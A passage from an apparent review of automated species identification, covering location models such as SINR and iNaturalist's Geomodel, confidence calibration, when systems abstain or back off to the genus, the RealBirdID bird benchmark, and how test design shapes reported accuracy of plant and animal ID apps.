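One solution, used by van Merriënboer and colleagues, is to use only each species' share of the records. If twice as many people visit a marsh, the records of both sedges should double and the ratio between them should stay the same. This works if people notice and photograph all species equally readily, which the researchers acknowledge is only an approximation.

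Another solution is to make up the absences. *Spatial Implicit Neural Representations for Global-Scale Species Mapping* (Cole, Van Horn and colleagues, 2023) did this with 35.5 million iNaturalist sightings of 47,375 species. Its method, SINR, trains a network to give every species a score between 0 and 1 at any latitude and longitude. At the location of each sighting, training raises the score of the species seen and lowers the scores of all the others. It also lowers every species' score at a random point on Earth. Most of these made-up absences are correct, because most species are missing from any given place. But a heron sighting also lowers the scores of frogs living in the same pond. Mac Aodha and colleagues, who used an earlier form of the method, call this "a very strong assumption".

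To stop the assumed absences from swamping the real sightings, Cole and colleagues gave each sighting 2,048 times the weight. This changes what the score means. In a well-visited area, where the random points matter little, the score that gives the lowest training error is about

score = 2048q / (2048q + 1 − q)

where q is the species' share of local records. A species with 5% of the records scores 0.99, and one with 0.25% scores 0.84. A 20-to-1 difference in frequency has shrunk to 1.2 to 1, and the photo that gave species A a 13% chance under Bayes' rule now gives it 72%. So the score is closer to an answer to "does it live here?" than to "how common is it here?". That helps rare residents, which strict use of local frequency would nearly always overrule. But if B really is 20 times commoner, 13% was the right figure.

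### How much accuracy place and date add

iNaturalist's Geomodel learns from the site's own observations and an elevation map. It replaced a simpler method that counted sightings in squares of one degree of latitude and longitude, and looked at the photo's square and the eight around it. In 2023 iNaturalist reported that top-1 accuracy was 75% from the image alone, 83% with the grid and 87% with the Geomodel, which means that location removed about half the errors.

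Location also improved accuracy in other tests, by varying amounts. Mac Aodha and colleagues used an iNaturalist image set with 8,142 species, and adding location raised accuracy from 60.2% to 72.4%. Larger images raised the classifier's accuracy without location to 66.2%, and adding location still improved it by 11 percentage points. Cole and colleagues measured gains of 4 to 7 points with their preferred training method on 39,444 species.

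These gains are probably slightly overstated, because people also use location when they identify the test photos. A commenter under iNaturalist's announcement doubts that anyone can reliably tell California's three *Pseudacris* tree frogs apart in the field, yet nearly all the identifications match a published range map. A location model that has learned the same map is scored as correct on those photos whichever species they show.

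In the formula, x can include the day of the year as well as the place. Adding the date raised accuracy only slightly in the test with 8,142 species, from 72.4% to 72.7%. The gain was 0.9 points on one set of bird photos, to which the researchers had attached real places and dates from eBird. These averages do not show the cases where the date matters most, such as telling apart two similar birds when only one leaves for the winter. SINR does not use dates, and soon after the Geomodel's launch a user pointed out that it listed birds as expected three or four months before they would arrive.

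### When the right species is in the wrong place

Suppose a species has just reached a new area, and the location model estimates one record of it for every 1,000 of a local look-alike. Even if a photo fits the newcomer 200 times better, the chance that it shows the newcomer is only 17%. If the model's estimate is correct, five out of six such photos show the local species, so it is sensible for the app to name the more likely species. But the app then misidentifies every such photo of the newcomer. The same happens with a rare resident: of every 23 photos like the one of species A, three show A, and the app labels all three B.

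If the location model gives a species a score of zero, the system cannot choose that species, whatever the photo shows. Cole and colleagues tried a strict filter of this kind, which ruled out every species without a sighting in the same map cell as the photo.

| Approximate size of map cell | Change in top-1 accuracy, compared with the image alone |
|---|---|
| 4.3 million km² | +3.5 points |
| 610,000 km² | +4.1 points |
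| 87,000 km² | +3.1 points |
| 12,400 km² | −0.9 points |

The filter did more harm than good when the cells were small, because many cells had no recorded sighting of a species that lives there. Mac Aodha and colleagues found that some simple location methods improved when every species had a small minimum score everywhere.

iNaturalist uses its Geomodel both ways, as a weight on the image scores and as a cut-off for the default list. The right species made the cut 94 times in 100. In the other six cases, a single wrong look-alike that does live nearby is enough to hide the right answer.

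A location filter can exclude a species that is present, as happened with the eastern grey squirrel, which people introduced to south-western British Columbia. In the 2024 forum thread *CV Has Stopped Recognizing Eastern Grey Squirrels In Introduced Range*, a user near Vancouver reports getting only native squirrels as suggestions, although the grey squirrel is by far the most commonly recorded squirrel there. It was still the best visual match, but the spot lay just outside the modelled range. A reply on iNaturalist's behalf explained, "We had to draw the line somewhere." In the 2017 mailing-list discussion *AI bad fail*, Loarie had already written that iNaturalist couldn't use observations to rule out species, because observations don't show a species' whole range.

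To help identify captive animals and garden plants, a location model must allow for species outside their native range. iNaturalist trained the launch version of its Geomodel on records of captive and cultivated organisms as well as wild ones, so that it would help people name garden plants. As a result, the model predicted the king protea, a South African shrub, in parts of California and Australia. But this training helps with an escaped pet only if people have already recorded the species in the area.

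Location works better as a reason to check a record than as a reason to reject it. iNaturalist ranked 2.1 million dragonfly observations by how unlikely their locations were and sent the 223 least likely to the dragonfly expert Dennis Paulson. He found that 197 were misidentified and the other 26 were not, including a slaty skimmer in Colorado, outside its known range. In a similar test on hoverflies, 267 of the 365 least likely records were misidentified. iNaturalist later added a tool that lists such records, described in its *Using the Geomodel to Highlight Unusual Observations*. One user who looked at the top 20 for Alaska judged 18 to be likely errors and two to be possible discoveries.

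A range extension is recorded only if someone enters the unlikely name. In *using range to identify species*, an iNaturalist discussion about two similar kingbirds, a user argues that naming birds by their known range never creates a false range extension, though it may miss a real one. But a location model trained on records named this way will learn the old range more strongly, and the next app user who photographs a bird outside that range will get the name of the local species.

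### Where few people take photos

Most of SINR's training sightings came from North America, Europe and New Zealand. Elsewhere, a location model has to extrapolate from distant records. The Geomodel's first version predicted two South American owl species in Antarctica, which Loarie attributed to the lack of Antarctic data.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Location Encoding Methods for Species Distribution Modelling* (Lange and Mac Aodha, 2026) compares many ways of describing a place to a range model, including coordinates, climate and satellite data. It also tests a rule that uses no model and scores a place by its distance from the nearest known sighting. Across 3,052 species worldwide, this rule scored 0.75 against experts' range maps, where 1 is perfect, and the best model scored 0.77. The best models had a clearer lead in California, at 0.68 against 0.54. For many species, then, distance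 to the nearest sighting accounts for most of the accuracy, but it doesn't help in places where nobody has looked.

Satellite data may help in places with few records, because an unvisited forest can resemble one that people have surveyed. OCELOT combines coordinates with satellite data and learns from about 2 billion records of 100,000 species. Training gives less weight to heavily visited places. The network also shares what it learns within each genus and family, so records of other sedges help it with a sedge that has few. To imitate remote areas, the researchers tested it on blocks of land up to 600 km across that they had left out of training. There, satellite data improved the ranking of likely species by 51% over coordinates alone. Cole and colleagues had found that environmental data added little, but they had tested their model only in the kinds of places where its sightings came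 from. Some of the 51% may be an artefact. Lange and Mac Aodha warn that the satellite model AlphaEarth, which OCELOT also uses, was trained on species records that may include the ones researchers later use for testing.

### What users reported after updates

In June 2025 iNaturalist switched the Geomodel to SINR training. According to its announcement, which a user copied into the forum thread *CV suggestions have gotten much, much worse at San Jacinto Mountain*, the new model makes better maps but still helps image identification less than the old one did. Earlier tests by Cole and colleagues had suggested that the two goals can conflict. Using all sightings instead of 100 per species improved their range maps but cut the gain in identification from 6.6 to 5.0 points.

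The user who started the thread had photographed pinedrops, a distinctive plant, on a Californian mountain, and got a list of plants that looked nothing like it. Pinedrops was the top visual match, but the Geomodel had ruled it out. The model's map is made of hexagons of about 1,800 km², and in steep country a single hexagon can include both desert and high forest. Other users reported the opposite error, such as a Pacific oyster expected in the Caribbean. Another example, from the title of an iNaturalist forum thread that August, was *Hesperia colorado*, a North American butterfly, expected in Croatia. Staff found possible errors in how the model handled elevation, and iNaturalist later went back to training on grid cells. Staff thought the new maps looked better overall, but the original pinedrops record was again just outside the expected range.

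These reports show what can go wrong but not how often, since few people start a thread about a correct suggestion. Changes in bird results are even harder to judge. A user reported worse suggestions for poor photos in *iNaturalist bird recognition regressed in the last month or so*, a thread from the winter of 2025–26. Another replied that, if anything, iNaturalist's own bird figures had risen, from 77–86% for the June model to 78–90% for the November one.

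The thread gives a convincing explanation for why users in Costa Rica and Panama started choosing the name of a toucan that lives much further south. Biologists had just split the collared aracari and made its southern form, *Pteroglossus erythropygius*, a separate species. Until the next update, both names had the old species' image score and map. The two birds could easily have been separated by location, but the model still treated them as one.

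### A text hint or a hard filter

A chat model usually has no location model, so it relies on what the user writes in the prompt. The small marsupial that ChatGPT misidentified at the Colombian reserves was *Metachirus myosuros*, a brown four-eyed opossum. The prompt named Colombia and described a triangular face, a long horizontal tail and possible banding. ChatGPT answered *Bassariscus sumichrasti*, the cacomistle, a raccoon relative found from southern Mexico to Panama. Its tail is ringed, so the mention of banding may have pushed ChatGPT towards that answer.

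Paez Salamanca explains that naming a country in a prompt may influence the answer but doesn't strictly exclude impossible species, and recommends adding geographic filters. The model only weighs "Colombia" against the description of the animal. A program that checked the answer against a list of Colombian mammals would have caught the error, though it wouldn't have supplied the right name.

When a classifier can identify only the genus, a location filter can sometimes supply the species. *ChiroEcho* (2026), a system that identifies European bats by their calls, looks up which species of that genus live in the region. If there is only one, the system returns its name, even if it never trained on that species. This raised the number of species it can name from 35 to 41 without further training. However, if a second species of the genus had newly arrived in the region, the system would give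 it the resident species' name.

The Colombian case carries the same risk. Panama borders Colombia, so a cacomistle could conceivably turn up on the Colombian side, and a strict national list would rule out the correct name for the first photo of it. A safer design keeps the image-only answer next to the filtered one and sends the photo to a person when the two answers differ. iNaturalist users can make a similar comparison themselves by including suggestions that are not expected nearby. People in the forum found the missing squirrel and pinedrops this way.

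## Confidence scores and the option of not naming a species

An app that passes doubtful photos to a person needs a way to tell which photos are doubtful. Most apps rely on the confidence score, the number that comes with each suggested name. A score of 0.9 often doesn't mean that the name has a 90% chance of being right.

### What a score of 0.9 means

iRecord, a British system for recording wildlife, gets most of its app's suggestions from a classifier built by Naturalis, the Dutch natural history museum. Skinner and Hutchinson, in *Image recognition in iRecord*, warn that it is risky to read this classifier's number as the chance that a name is right, because it depends heavily on the model and its training images.

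Training causes part of the problem, because the training program keeps pushing the right name's share towards 1 even after the network ranks nearly all its training photos correctly. It can easily lower the error further by making every raw score larger. Doubling the Kraków butterfly's raw scores, from 3.0, 2.6 and 0.5 to 6.0, 5.2 and 1.0, raises the top share from 57% to 69%, although the ranking and the evidence in the photo stay the same.

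Calibration is how well the scores match the share of answers that are right. To measure it, a tester runs the classifier on photos with known names, sorts the answers into bands by score, and compares each band's average score with its share of right answers. An invented test of 1,000 photos might look like this:

| Score band | Photos | Average score | Right answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
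| 0.9 to 1 | 500 | 96% | 92% | 4 points |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 200 | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | 200 | 55% | 45% | 10 points |
| Below 0.4 | 100 | 30% | 25% | 5 points |

A common summary, the expected calibration error, averages the gaps and weights each band by its number of photos:

ECE = (n₁ × |a₁ − s₁| + n₂ × |a₂ − s₂| + …) / N

Here n is the number of photos in a band, a is the share of right answers, s is the average score and N is the total number of photos. The result for this test is 6.5 points. The usual fix is to divide all the raw scores by one number, chosen to shrink the gaps on photos held back from training. For the butterfly, dividing by two would undo the doubling.

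Confidence scores can be accurate on average but much too high for one group of species. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 photos a score of 0.90 and names 900 of them correctly, so its scores are perfectly calibrated overall. Of these photos, 900 show easy plants and 100 show sedges. If the model names 873 of the easy plants correctly, it names only 27 of the sedges correctly.

Scores can also be well calibrated in testing but not in use, because calibration depends on the mix of species in the photos. For the two species that look identical, the network gives every photo a 95% score for the common name. That name is right 95% of the time on test photos with the same mix as the training photos. In a marsh where half the individuals belong to the rare species, the score is still 95%, but the name is right only half the time.

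Poor photos can also produce misleading scores. Blur may erase a small diagnostic feature but leave the general colours and background, which can be enough to give a high score to a species with many training photos. Testing only on clear photos wouldn't reveal this. A photo unlike anything in the training set can also get a misleading score, because softmax still produces scores that add up to 100%.

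Test photos sometimes have the same gap as the training photos. iNaturalist's classifier identifies adult tussock moths as the banded species with a score above 99%, though the species can't be told apart from photos of adults. That score would probably look well calibrated on the test photos, because nearly all the labelled adults are banded tussock moths.

Scores are still useful. In the Alberta plant study, Wanigasinghe and colleagues found that wrong names got lower scores than right ones in both iNaturalist and Flora Incognita. But iNaturalist's scores were lower for right and wrong names alike, so a 60 in one app isn't equivalent to a 60 in the other.

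Combining several photos of a plant generally lowered the scores, even though it made the names more accurate. The averaging formula helps explain this. Suppose the model scores a sedge 0.8 and its only rival 0.2 on each of two photos. The average is still 0.8, but if the photos are independent clues and the two species are equally common, the odds should multiply from 4 to 1 for each photo to 16 to 1 for both, a 94% chance. Averaging doesn't raise the score to reflect the combined evidence, so a user who trusted the lower score would be too cautious.

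### Answering fewer photos

A system can make fewer mistakes by leaving some photos unnamed. Suppose it names all 1,000 photos in a batch and gets 80% right, which means 200 errors. If it names only the 600 with the highest confidence scores and gets 95% of those right, it makes 30 errors. But the number of correct names also falls, from 800 to 570, because the system would have named 230 of the 400 unnamed photos correctly.

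Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the harm a wrong name does. Suppose a wrong name does c times as much harm as a right name does good, and the name has a chance p of being right. Giving the name is worthwhile if p − c(1 − p) is above zero, which means

p > c / (1 + c)

If a wrong name does as much harm as a right name does good, any name with more than a 50% chance of being right is worth giving, and the system should have answered the other 400 photos too. If a wrong name does four times as much harm, the threshold rises to 80%. For a mushroom that someone plans to eat, the harm could easily be 1,000 or more times the benefit, which puts the threshold above 99.9%. No app tested so far comes close to that.

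This formula needs a real probability, so it works only with calibrated scores. Picking the best 600 photos only requires right names to score higher than wrong ones, but calibration alone doesn't ensure that. For example, a system that is right on 80% of photos and gives every photo a score of 0.80 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't be used to choose which photos to leave unnamed.

The safest way to choose a cut-off is to test several on checked photos like those users will submit. In the British camera-trap study *Standing on Open Shoulders*, the developer instead chose new cut-offs for a retrained classifier and its animal detector using 4,626 images from the project's own archive. On those images, the detector's F1 score rose from 0.929 to 0.943. On 20,212 images from MammalWeb, a citizen-science project, the same cut-offs barely changed accuracy (88.9%, compared with 88.8%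 before) and lowered the average F1 across species from 0.850 to 0.837. The system labelled fewer empty images as animals but missed more real animals.

### Backing off to the genus

When a system is unsure of the species, it can often name a broader group instead of giving no answer. Suppose a classifier gives three sedges of the genus *Carex* scores of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.20, and everything else shares the remaining 0.05. If the scores are calibrated, the top species name has a 60% chance of being wrong. The scores for the genus add up to 0.95, so "*Carex*" has a 5% chance of being wrong. The software can keep adding up scores for larger groups, such as the family, until the total passes its cut-off.

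The genus name is less informative, since *Carex* has around 2,000 species worldwide. An app can partly make up for this by listing the three likely species under the genus name.

Adding up scores works only when the look-alikes are close relatives. A young mushroom might get 0.48 for the death cap and 0.47 for the paddy straw mushroom. These species belong to different families, so the total first passes 0.9 at the order Agaricales, which includes most gilled mushrooms. Adding up scores also doesn't help when one species wrongly gets nearly the whole score, as with the tussock moths.

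In the Alberta results, when Flora Incognita named the wrong species, it had the right genus 44% of the time, compared with 21% for iNaturalist. Naming only the genus would have corrected fewer than half of either app's errors, even with a perfect choice of when to do so.

### Bird photos that no one could name

In *RealBirdID*, Lawrence, Chasmai and colleagues (2026) tested whether models decline to name a species when a photo doesn't show enough. They started with 1.4 million bird observations from iNaturalist, including those that had never reached research grade. Software kept the first photo of each observation if it showed a bird and was of reasonable quality, which left about 410,000 photos. The researchers then searched identifiers' comments for reasons nobody could name the species, and kept records that the community had identified no further than the genus. An expert with a field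 guide checked a subset, and the researchers used those checks to improve the search.

This produced 3,253 unanswerable photos. A photo is unanswerable because the bird's call is needed, the angle or an obstacle hides a feature, or the image is too poor. Crows and ravens are the most common genus, followed by large gulls, kingbirds, and the *Empidonax* flycatchers, which include the alder and willow flycatchers. For comparison, the researchers collected 31,885 answerable, research-grade photos of 3,442 species in the same genera, with up to 200 photos per species.

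| Model | Right species, answerable photos | Right genus, answerable photos | Right genus, unanswerable photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioCLIP | 17.0% | 57.0% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.7% | 52.8% | 60.1% |
| GPT-5 | 10.4% | 45.6% | 58.6% |

All three models usually named the wrong species, even on the answerable photos. They had the right genus for about six in ten unanswerable photos, so naming only the genus would have been correct for those.

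Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 date from 2025 and are now several versions old. The researchers also ran both at their lowest reasoning setting and gave them only the photo and the question "What is the species of this bird?". Current models would presumably do better, especially if given the place and date. A newer version of BioCLIP scored 41% for species, but the researchers left it out of the main comparison because its training collection contained 56.5% of the answerable photos and only 1.1% of the unanswerable ones.

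The models' confidence scores helped somewhat to identify the better answers. When the researchers removed answerable photos step by step, starting with those GPT-5 was least confident about, its species accuracy on the remaining photos averaged 21.5% across all the steps, about twice its accuracy on the full set.

The confidence scores hardly separated answerable photos from unanswerable ones. Lawrence and colleagues measured the percent chance that a random answerable photo gets a higher confidence score than a random unanswerable one, so 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The 16 models in the main comparison ranged from 39 to 53. Fifteen were below 50, meaning they tended to give slightly higher confidence scores to the photos that nobody could identify.

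The poor result is partly due to the choice of photos. The answerable set includes thousands of obscure birds from around the world, while the unanswerable set has many crows and gulls. A model with little information about an obscure babbler should give its photo a low score, even if an expert could name the bird at once. The test therefore mixes uncertainty from the model's lack of knowledge with uncertainty from missing evidence in the photo. Comparing photos within a single genus would separate the two better. Still, none of these models' scores are much help for spotting photos that can't be identified to species.

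Lawrence and colleagues also tried lists of species likely to occur at each photo's location, made with SINR, the range model from the previous section. The lists raised the average on a 100-point combined measure of accuracy and specificity from 57 to 88. Part of that gain is artificial, because the lists almost always contained only species from the right genus. The average for separating the two sets of photos rose only from 45.8 to 47.7, and for the general-purpose models it fell. One possible reason is that a shorter list raises the top score whatever the photo shows, since with only two names left, the top one gets at least 50%.

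Chat models can also decline by saying so, and the researchers tested how much the wording of the request affects this. They gave four open models 15 rewordings of each of three instructions, using only the unanswerable photos. With a plain question, InternVL3 typically declined 3% to 23% of the photos, depending on the wording. Qwen2.5-VL declined 15% on average with a plain question and 67% when told to refuse if unsure. Gemma 3 almost never declined, whatever the instruction. Mentioning that a photo might be unanswerable did not have the same effect as telling the model to refuse.

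A model that declined to name a species for two thirds of all photos would also score about 67%, so the increase from 15% to 67% shows only that the wording changes how often the model declines. To tell whether it declines the right photos, we would also need to know how often it declines answerable ones.

The models also often gave the wrong reasons. They mostly cited image quality. When the real problem was the angle or something blocking the view, Qwen2.5-VL cited quality in 42% of the cases it declined. Almost no answer mentioned that the bird's call was needed. Blur is visible in a photo, but even a sharp photo of a flycatcher doesn't show that its species differs from another mainly in song. The model has to connect that fact with the bird in the picture.

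### What working systems do when unsure

Deployed systems differ widely in their rules for doubtful photos.

| System | Rule |
|---|---|
| Flora Incognita | No name if the top score is below 0.2, and several names if it is between 0.2 and 0.7 |
| iRecord | Three names, in red for scores up to 39%, amber for 40% to 69% and green from 70% |
| iNaturalist | A ranked list of species, sometimes with a broader group on top |
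| SpeciesNet | A genus, family or still broader group |
| DeepFaune | "Undefined" if the score is below 0.5 or 0.8, depending on how the user runs it |

Flora Incognita's lower cut-off removed only 4% of the photos in the Alberta study, and about a fifth of the top names for the remaining photos were wrong. The rule for middling scores probably matters more than the cut-off, because users who see a list of several names can tell that the identification is uncertain.

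iRecord's three-name list has a measurable benefit. In a 2026 test on 6.2 million images, the first suggestion was right for 83% of images, and one of the three was right for 89%. Skinner and Hutchinson introduced the colour bands to reduce the risk from overconfident scores. They report that higher scores were more often right, but not how often a green suggestion was right in each group of species. That matters because accuracy varies a lot. Among mayflies, caddisflies and stoneflies, for instance, the classifier named 80% of adults correctly but only 40% of juveniles. The test also used only records that a checker had accepted, so it says little about photos that no one can identify.

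iNaturalist's broader suggestions come from two sources. Some groups are labels in their own right, which began to appear with the 2019 model, according to iNaturalist's *Vision Model Updates*. Other groups come from adding up scores. A comment under one of iNaturalist's model announcements describes how the software rolls species scores up the tree of life to find a common ancestor with a higher combined score.

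SpeciesNet backs off to broader labels the most, and *Standing on Open Shoulders* shows how this reduces its exact identifications. On the 20,212 MammalWeb images, SpeciesNet answered "rabbit and hare family" 2,609 times, "cervidae family" (deer) 2,264 times, "animal" 734 times, "bird" 653 times and "mammal" 506 times. Those five labels made up a third of its answers. It gave the exact species, or correctly reported an empty image, for 59.0% of images.

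The study also scored the models more leniently, accepting any label at least as specific as DeepFaune's. "Squirrel" then counted as right for a grey squirrel, because DeepFaune doesn't separate squirrel species.

| Model | Accuracy, exact species | Accuracy, lenient | Names that were right (precision) | Animals found (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeciesNet | 59.0% | 73.4% | 91% | 61% |
| DeepFaune v1.5.0 | 56.5% | 91.4% | 89% | 83% |
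| DeepFaune-UK v1.3 | 90.6% | 90.6% | 84% | 88% |

The last two columns use the lenient scoring and average over species. SpeciesNet's names were the most reliable, but only by about 2 points over DeepFaune's, and it missed many more animals. Withholding species names that often doesn't seem worth the small gain in reliability, though the two systems also differ in other ways.

Even under the lenient score, "deer family" is as wrong for a roe deer as "fox" would be. DeepFaune's "undefined" also counts as an error, so raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.8 lowered its lenient accuracy from 91.4% to 89.5%. A system can never gain accuracy under this kind of scoring by declining to name a species. To judge the higher cut-off, a user would also need to know how many wrong names it prevented.

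A system that declines to name a species too rarely mislabels images it should have left unnamed. DeepFaune-UK has no label for an empty image, so if the detector mistakes a bush for an animal, the classifier still names a species. This happened in 30% of empty images, compared with 7% for SpeciesNet. DeepFaune-UK v1.3 also labelled 242 images as muntjac, a small deer. None showed muntjac, and 203 showed roe deer.

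Whether a broad answer is good enough depends on what it is used for. In England and Wales, the closed seasons for culling differ between deer species, so a survey that reports only "deer" can't support a lawful cull. Declining to name a species does little harm in a feeder that gives fertility-control bait to invasive grey squirrels but must keep out native red ones, because the feeder stays shut and a few grey squirrels miss the bait.

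### The dispute over specificity on iNaturalist

iNaturalist users have long argued about how often its classifier should stop above species. In *Change computer vision suggestions to only above species level* (2019), one user was already directing another to earlier threads on the subject. *Computer suggestion being ''too precise''* describes a New Zealand spider genus with at least 20 species that differ mainly in their reproductive organs. The classifier kept naming the commonest one, and there were too few identifiers to correct the records.

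The longest discussion is *Force computer vision to back off on the specificity of suggested IDs*, which had 95 replies by September 2026. The spider identifier who started it uses the grass spider *Agelenopsis potteri* as an example. In parts of Canada and Europe, it has few or no similar relatives, so people there can name it from a photo. The classifier learned the species from such records and now suggests it across the United States, where several grass spiders look the same. In about an hour, the identifier saw more than half a dozen new American records under that name, and nobody could confirm any of them.

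The identifier proposes three remedies. iNaturalist could stop suggesting a species in regions where people keep moving its records back to a broader group. It could favour the genus where most records are already stuck at that level. Or people could set limits by hand for particular groups. Supporters argue that volunteers can't keep up with the wrong names and that trying wears them out. A professional taxonomist in the thread on mis-learned species adds that the errors end up in the Global Biodiversity Information Facility, where students and scientists use them. The taxonomist would stop species suggestions wherever specialists need to dissect the animal, even in places where only one species occurs.

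Opponents of manual limits worry about who would set them. iNaturalist has no formal way to recognise expertise, and people might wrongly list plants as impossible to identify because the printed key relies on microscopic parts. An expert or a classifier may still recognise such a plant by its overall look. Manual limits also need updating as identifiers sort out difficult groups. Automatic limits avoid that work, but one user fears that volunteers would have to correct records region by region to reach the threshold.

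A researcher who studies the spotted lanternfly, an Asian insect that has invaded North America, raises a different objection. The researcher points out that people often first report invasive species on iNaturalist, and that some of these reports might never reach species level if the app offered only a genus outside a species' known range. Another user in the same thread replies that someone who knows the species could still confirm it, and that such records ought to meet a higher standard anyway. That seems right for a conspicuous insect that many people look for, but less so for a beetle that only a few people in the country can recognise.

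Vaguer suggestions also have drawbacks for ordinary users. One user complains that the classifier now gives only a genus for common Caribbean species it had named correctly for about a decade. Another suspects that recent changes to the Geomodel are the cause. Some identifiers prefer a wrong but similar species to a very broad label, because such errors are easier to find and correct.

iNaturalist is working on a change that would suggest a genus or family when confidence in the species is low. According to a staff statement that a user quotes in *When the CV has confidently mis-learned a species*, it was due by the end of 2026. This should help with photos like the three sedges, where the scores are split. As another user points out, it probably won't help with the tussock moths, because a cut-off can't catch a wrong name that scores above 99%.

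For those species, the correction has to come from something other than the confidence score. Users in several threads suggest using people's disagreements. A user in *Once something is incorrectly in the CV model, there's no removing it* argues that training rewards the classifier for matching a species name but hardly penalises it when many similar photos carry objections to that name. In *The Future of iNat*, a user asks iNaturalist to build genus and higher groups into training. Another proposal would compare the classifier's suggestions with research-grade names after every update and flag the worst species. That would find ordinary mistakes but miss cases where the research-grade names came from the same wrong suggestion.

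Hand-set limits could work too, but they would need more detail than one setting per species. A moth specialist on the forum lists many cases in which the right taxonomic level depends on location. *Datana drexelii* is easy to name in Canada and New England, but not further south, where it overlaps with a similar moth. For tussock moths, the limits would also have to account for life stage. The specialist says the classifier's suggestions never consider life stage and only sometimes consider location.

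## How often apps and volunteer checkers get the name right

Some wrong names get past confidence scores, leaving people to catch them. It is hard to say how many, because published accuracy figures for photo identification range from 9.5%, for GPT-5.2 on Colombian animals, to 98.8%, for Flora Incognita on plants. Wanigasinghe and colleagues reviewed 14 tests of plant apps published between 2019 and 2025 and found accuracy from 44% to 98.8%, with an average of 73.5%.

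Much of that spread comes from choices the testers made. *More than rapid identification* (Rzanny, Bebber and colleagues, 2024), from the team that builds Flora Incognita, reports the highest figure. *Evaluation of the e-Surveyor Mobile Application for Undertaking Plant Surveys* (Ridding, McCracken and colleagues, 2026), a study of volunteers using a British habitat-survey app, reports a much lower one.

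| Test | Who chose the photos | Species | Source of the true name | Doubtful photos | What counted as right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paez Salamanca, GPT-5.2 | A program, drawing on iNaturalist | Many obscure | Agreement among iNaturalist users | Model had to name a species | Exact species | 9.5% |
| Ridding and colleagues, e-Surveyor | 37 volunteers | Whatever grew in English grassland | Botanists' lists for the same plots | Counted as wrong if unclear | Species | 71% |
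| Wanigasinghe and colleagues, Flora Incognita | Botanists, who marked the plants | Whatever grew in the Alberta plots | The botanists, with vouchers | Left out if the top score was below 0.2 | Species, or a merged group of look-alikes | 79.2% |
| Skinner and Hutchinson, iRecord | People who record wildlife | Whatever they sent in | A checker who accepted the record | Left out if no checker accepted a name | First suggestion | 83% |
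| iNaturalist's classifier, 2024 | iNaturalist users | Mostly common | Agreement among users | Left out if users had not agreed | The users' name | 90.7% |
| Rzanny and colleagues, Flora Incognita | Professionals | Mixed, including the difficult genus *Alchemilla* | The professionals, then three experts where the app disagreed | Not counted as errors | Species, including under an older name | 98.8% |

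In the two tests with the lowest results, a doubtful photo usually became an error. The other four left most such photos out.

The mix of species matters just as much, because overall accuracy is a weighted average:

A = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

An app's overall accuracy is the average of its accuracy on each kind of photo, weighted by that kind's share of the test. In the Alberta plots, iNaturalist was right on 31.9% of photos of grasses and their relatives and 79.3% of photos of herbs. At those rates, it would score 75% on a test with one grass photo in ten and the rest herbs, and 51% on a test with six in ten.

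How much each species affects an accuracy figure also depends on whether the test counts photos or species. Scholten (2025), in *Should AI Replace Field Botanists?*, tested four apps on images of 518 plant species from New York State. Each species counted once, so an obscure holly counted as much as a roadside weed. The first suggestion was correct for about 51% of the species "across all 4 applications", which could mean the average of the four apps or the share of species that all four got right. If it means the share, each app alone did at least that well and probably a good deal better. The two best apps gave the right genus for at least 95% of species, so accepting a correct genus as a right answer would have made their results near-perfect on the same photos. Species with many local relatives in the same genus were harder for at least some of the apps to identify.

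### When the reference name is wrong

A test is only as reliable as the names it treats as correct. Rzanny and colleagues ran Flora Incognita on 842 photos that professional botanists had already identified, apparently the same photos used in an earlier test of free apps, *Assessing the accuracy of free automated plant identification applications* (Hart, Bosley and colleagues, 2023). The app's names matched the botanists' for 94.4% of the photos. Three plant experts then reviewed the mismatches and consulted specialists on the hardest groups.

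Some of the original labels were wrong. In other cases, the app and the botanists had used different names for the same species. Some photos showed plants too young for anyone to confirm either name. According to Botany One's *Plant ID Apps Can Match Expert Botanists at Species Recognition*, the app was definitely right on 819 photos and wrong on eight, and the experts couldn't decide on 14.

The 819 photos are 97.3% of the total. Without the 14 undecided photos, the figure is 99.0%, so most of those 14 can't have been counted as errors in the published 98.8%. That's defensible, but Ridding and colleagues did the opposite with their unclear photos.

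The experts also re-examined only the photos where the app and the label disagreed. If both gave the same wrong name, the photo still counted as correct, so the review could raise the app's score but not lower it. This probably matters little if the botanists named the plants without using an app, since two independent sources seldom make the same mistake. Rzanny and colleagues suggest using apps to find mislabelled photos in scientific collections, especially where several apps disagree with the label.

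iNaturalist's classifier has the reverse problem, because its test labels come from users who may have seen its suggestions. In the forum thread *Identification Quality On iNaturalist*, a member of the iNaturalist team warns against comparing the classifier's accuracy with that of research-grade records, since one figure measures agreement with users and the other measures users' agreement with experts. Suppose 5% of the users' names are wrong. A classifier that matches 90.7% of them could be right on anything from 86% of the photos, if it repeats all of the users' errors, to 96%, if it avoids them all. The more often users take their errors from the classifier, the closer the truth lies to 86%.

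### Volunteers in a meadow

The e-Surveyor trial is useful because it let ordinary users choose what to photograph, which few tests do. Ridding and colleagues held seven workshops in central and southern England between June and August 2024. Thirty-seven volunteers completed 51 surveys, trying in each to list every plant in a 25-square-metre plot of grassland. The app sent their photos to Pl@ntNet's classifier, limited to plants of western Europe, and filled in the top suggestion automatically, though users could change it. Two or three botanists also surveyed most of the plots.

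The app named 71% of the recorded plants correctly to species and 87% to family. Completeness was much lower. Of all the species in an average plot:

| Outcome | Share of species |
|---|---|
| Volunteers recorded it correctly | 45% |
| Volunteers recorded it under a wrong name | 9% |
| Volunteers missed it | 43% |
| Only the volunteers found it | 3% |

Volunteers overlooked far more species than they misnamed, and a better classifier would not help with a plant that nobody photographs. They were more likely to record a species correctly if it was abundant, in flower, and not a grass, sedge or rush. The 9% looks low for an app that got 29% of its records wrong, presumably because the researchers could not match many wrong records to a particular plant in the plot.

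The wrong names distorted the combined list more. Using the app, the volunteers together recorded 246 species, 77% more than the botanists' 139, even though they found fewer per plot (17 against 23). At least 107 species on the volunteers' list were therefore missing from the botanists', and most of them were not in the meadows. Some were non-native plants that the western European list allowed.

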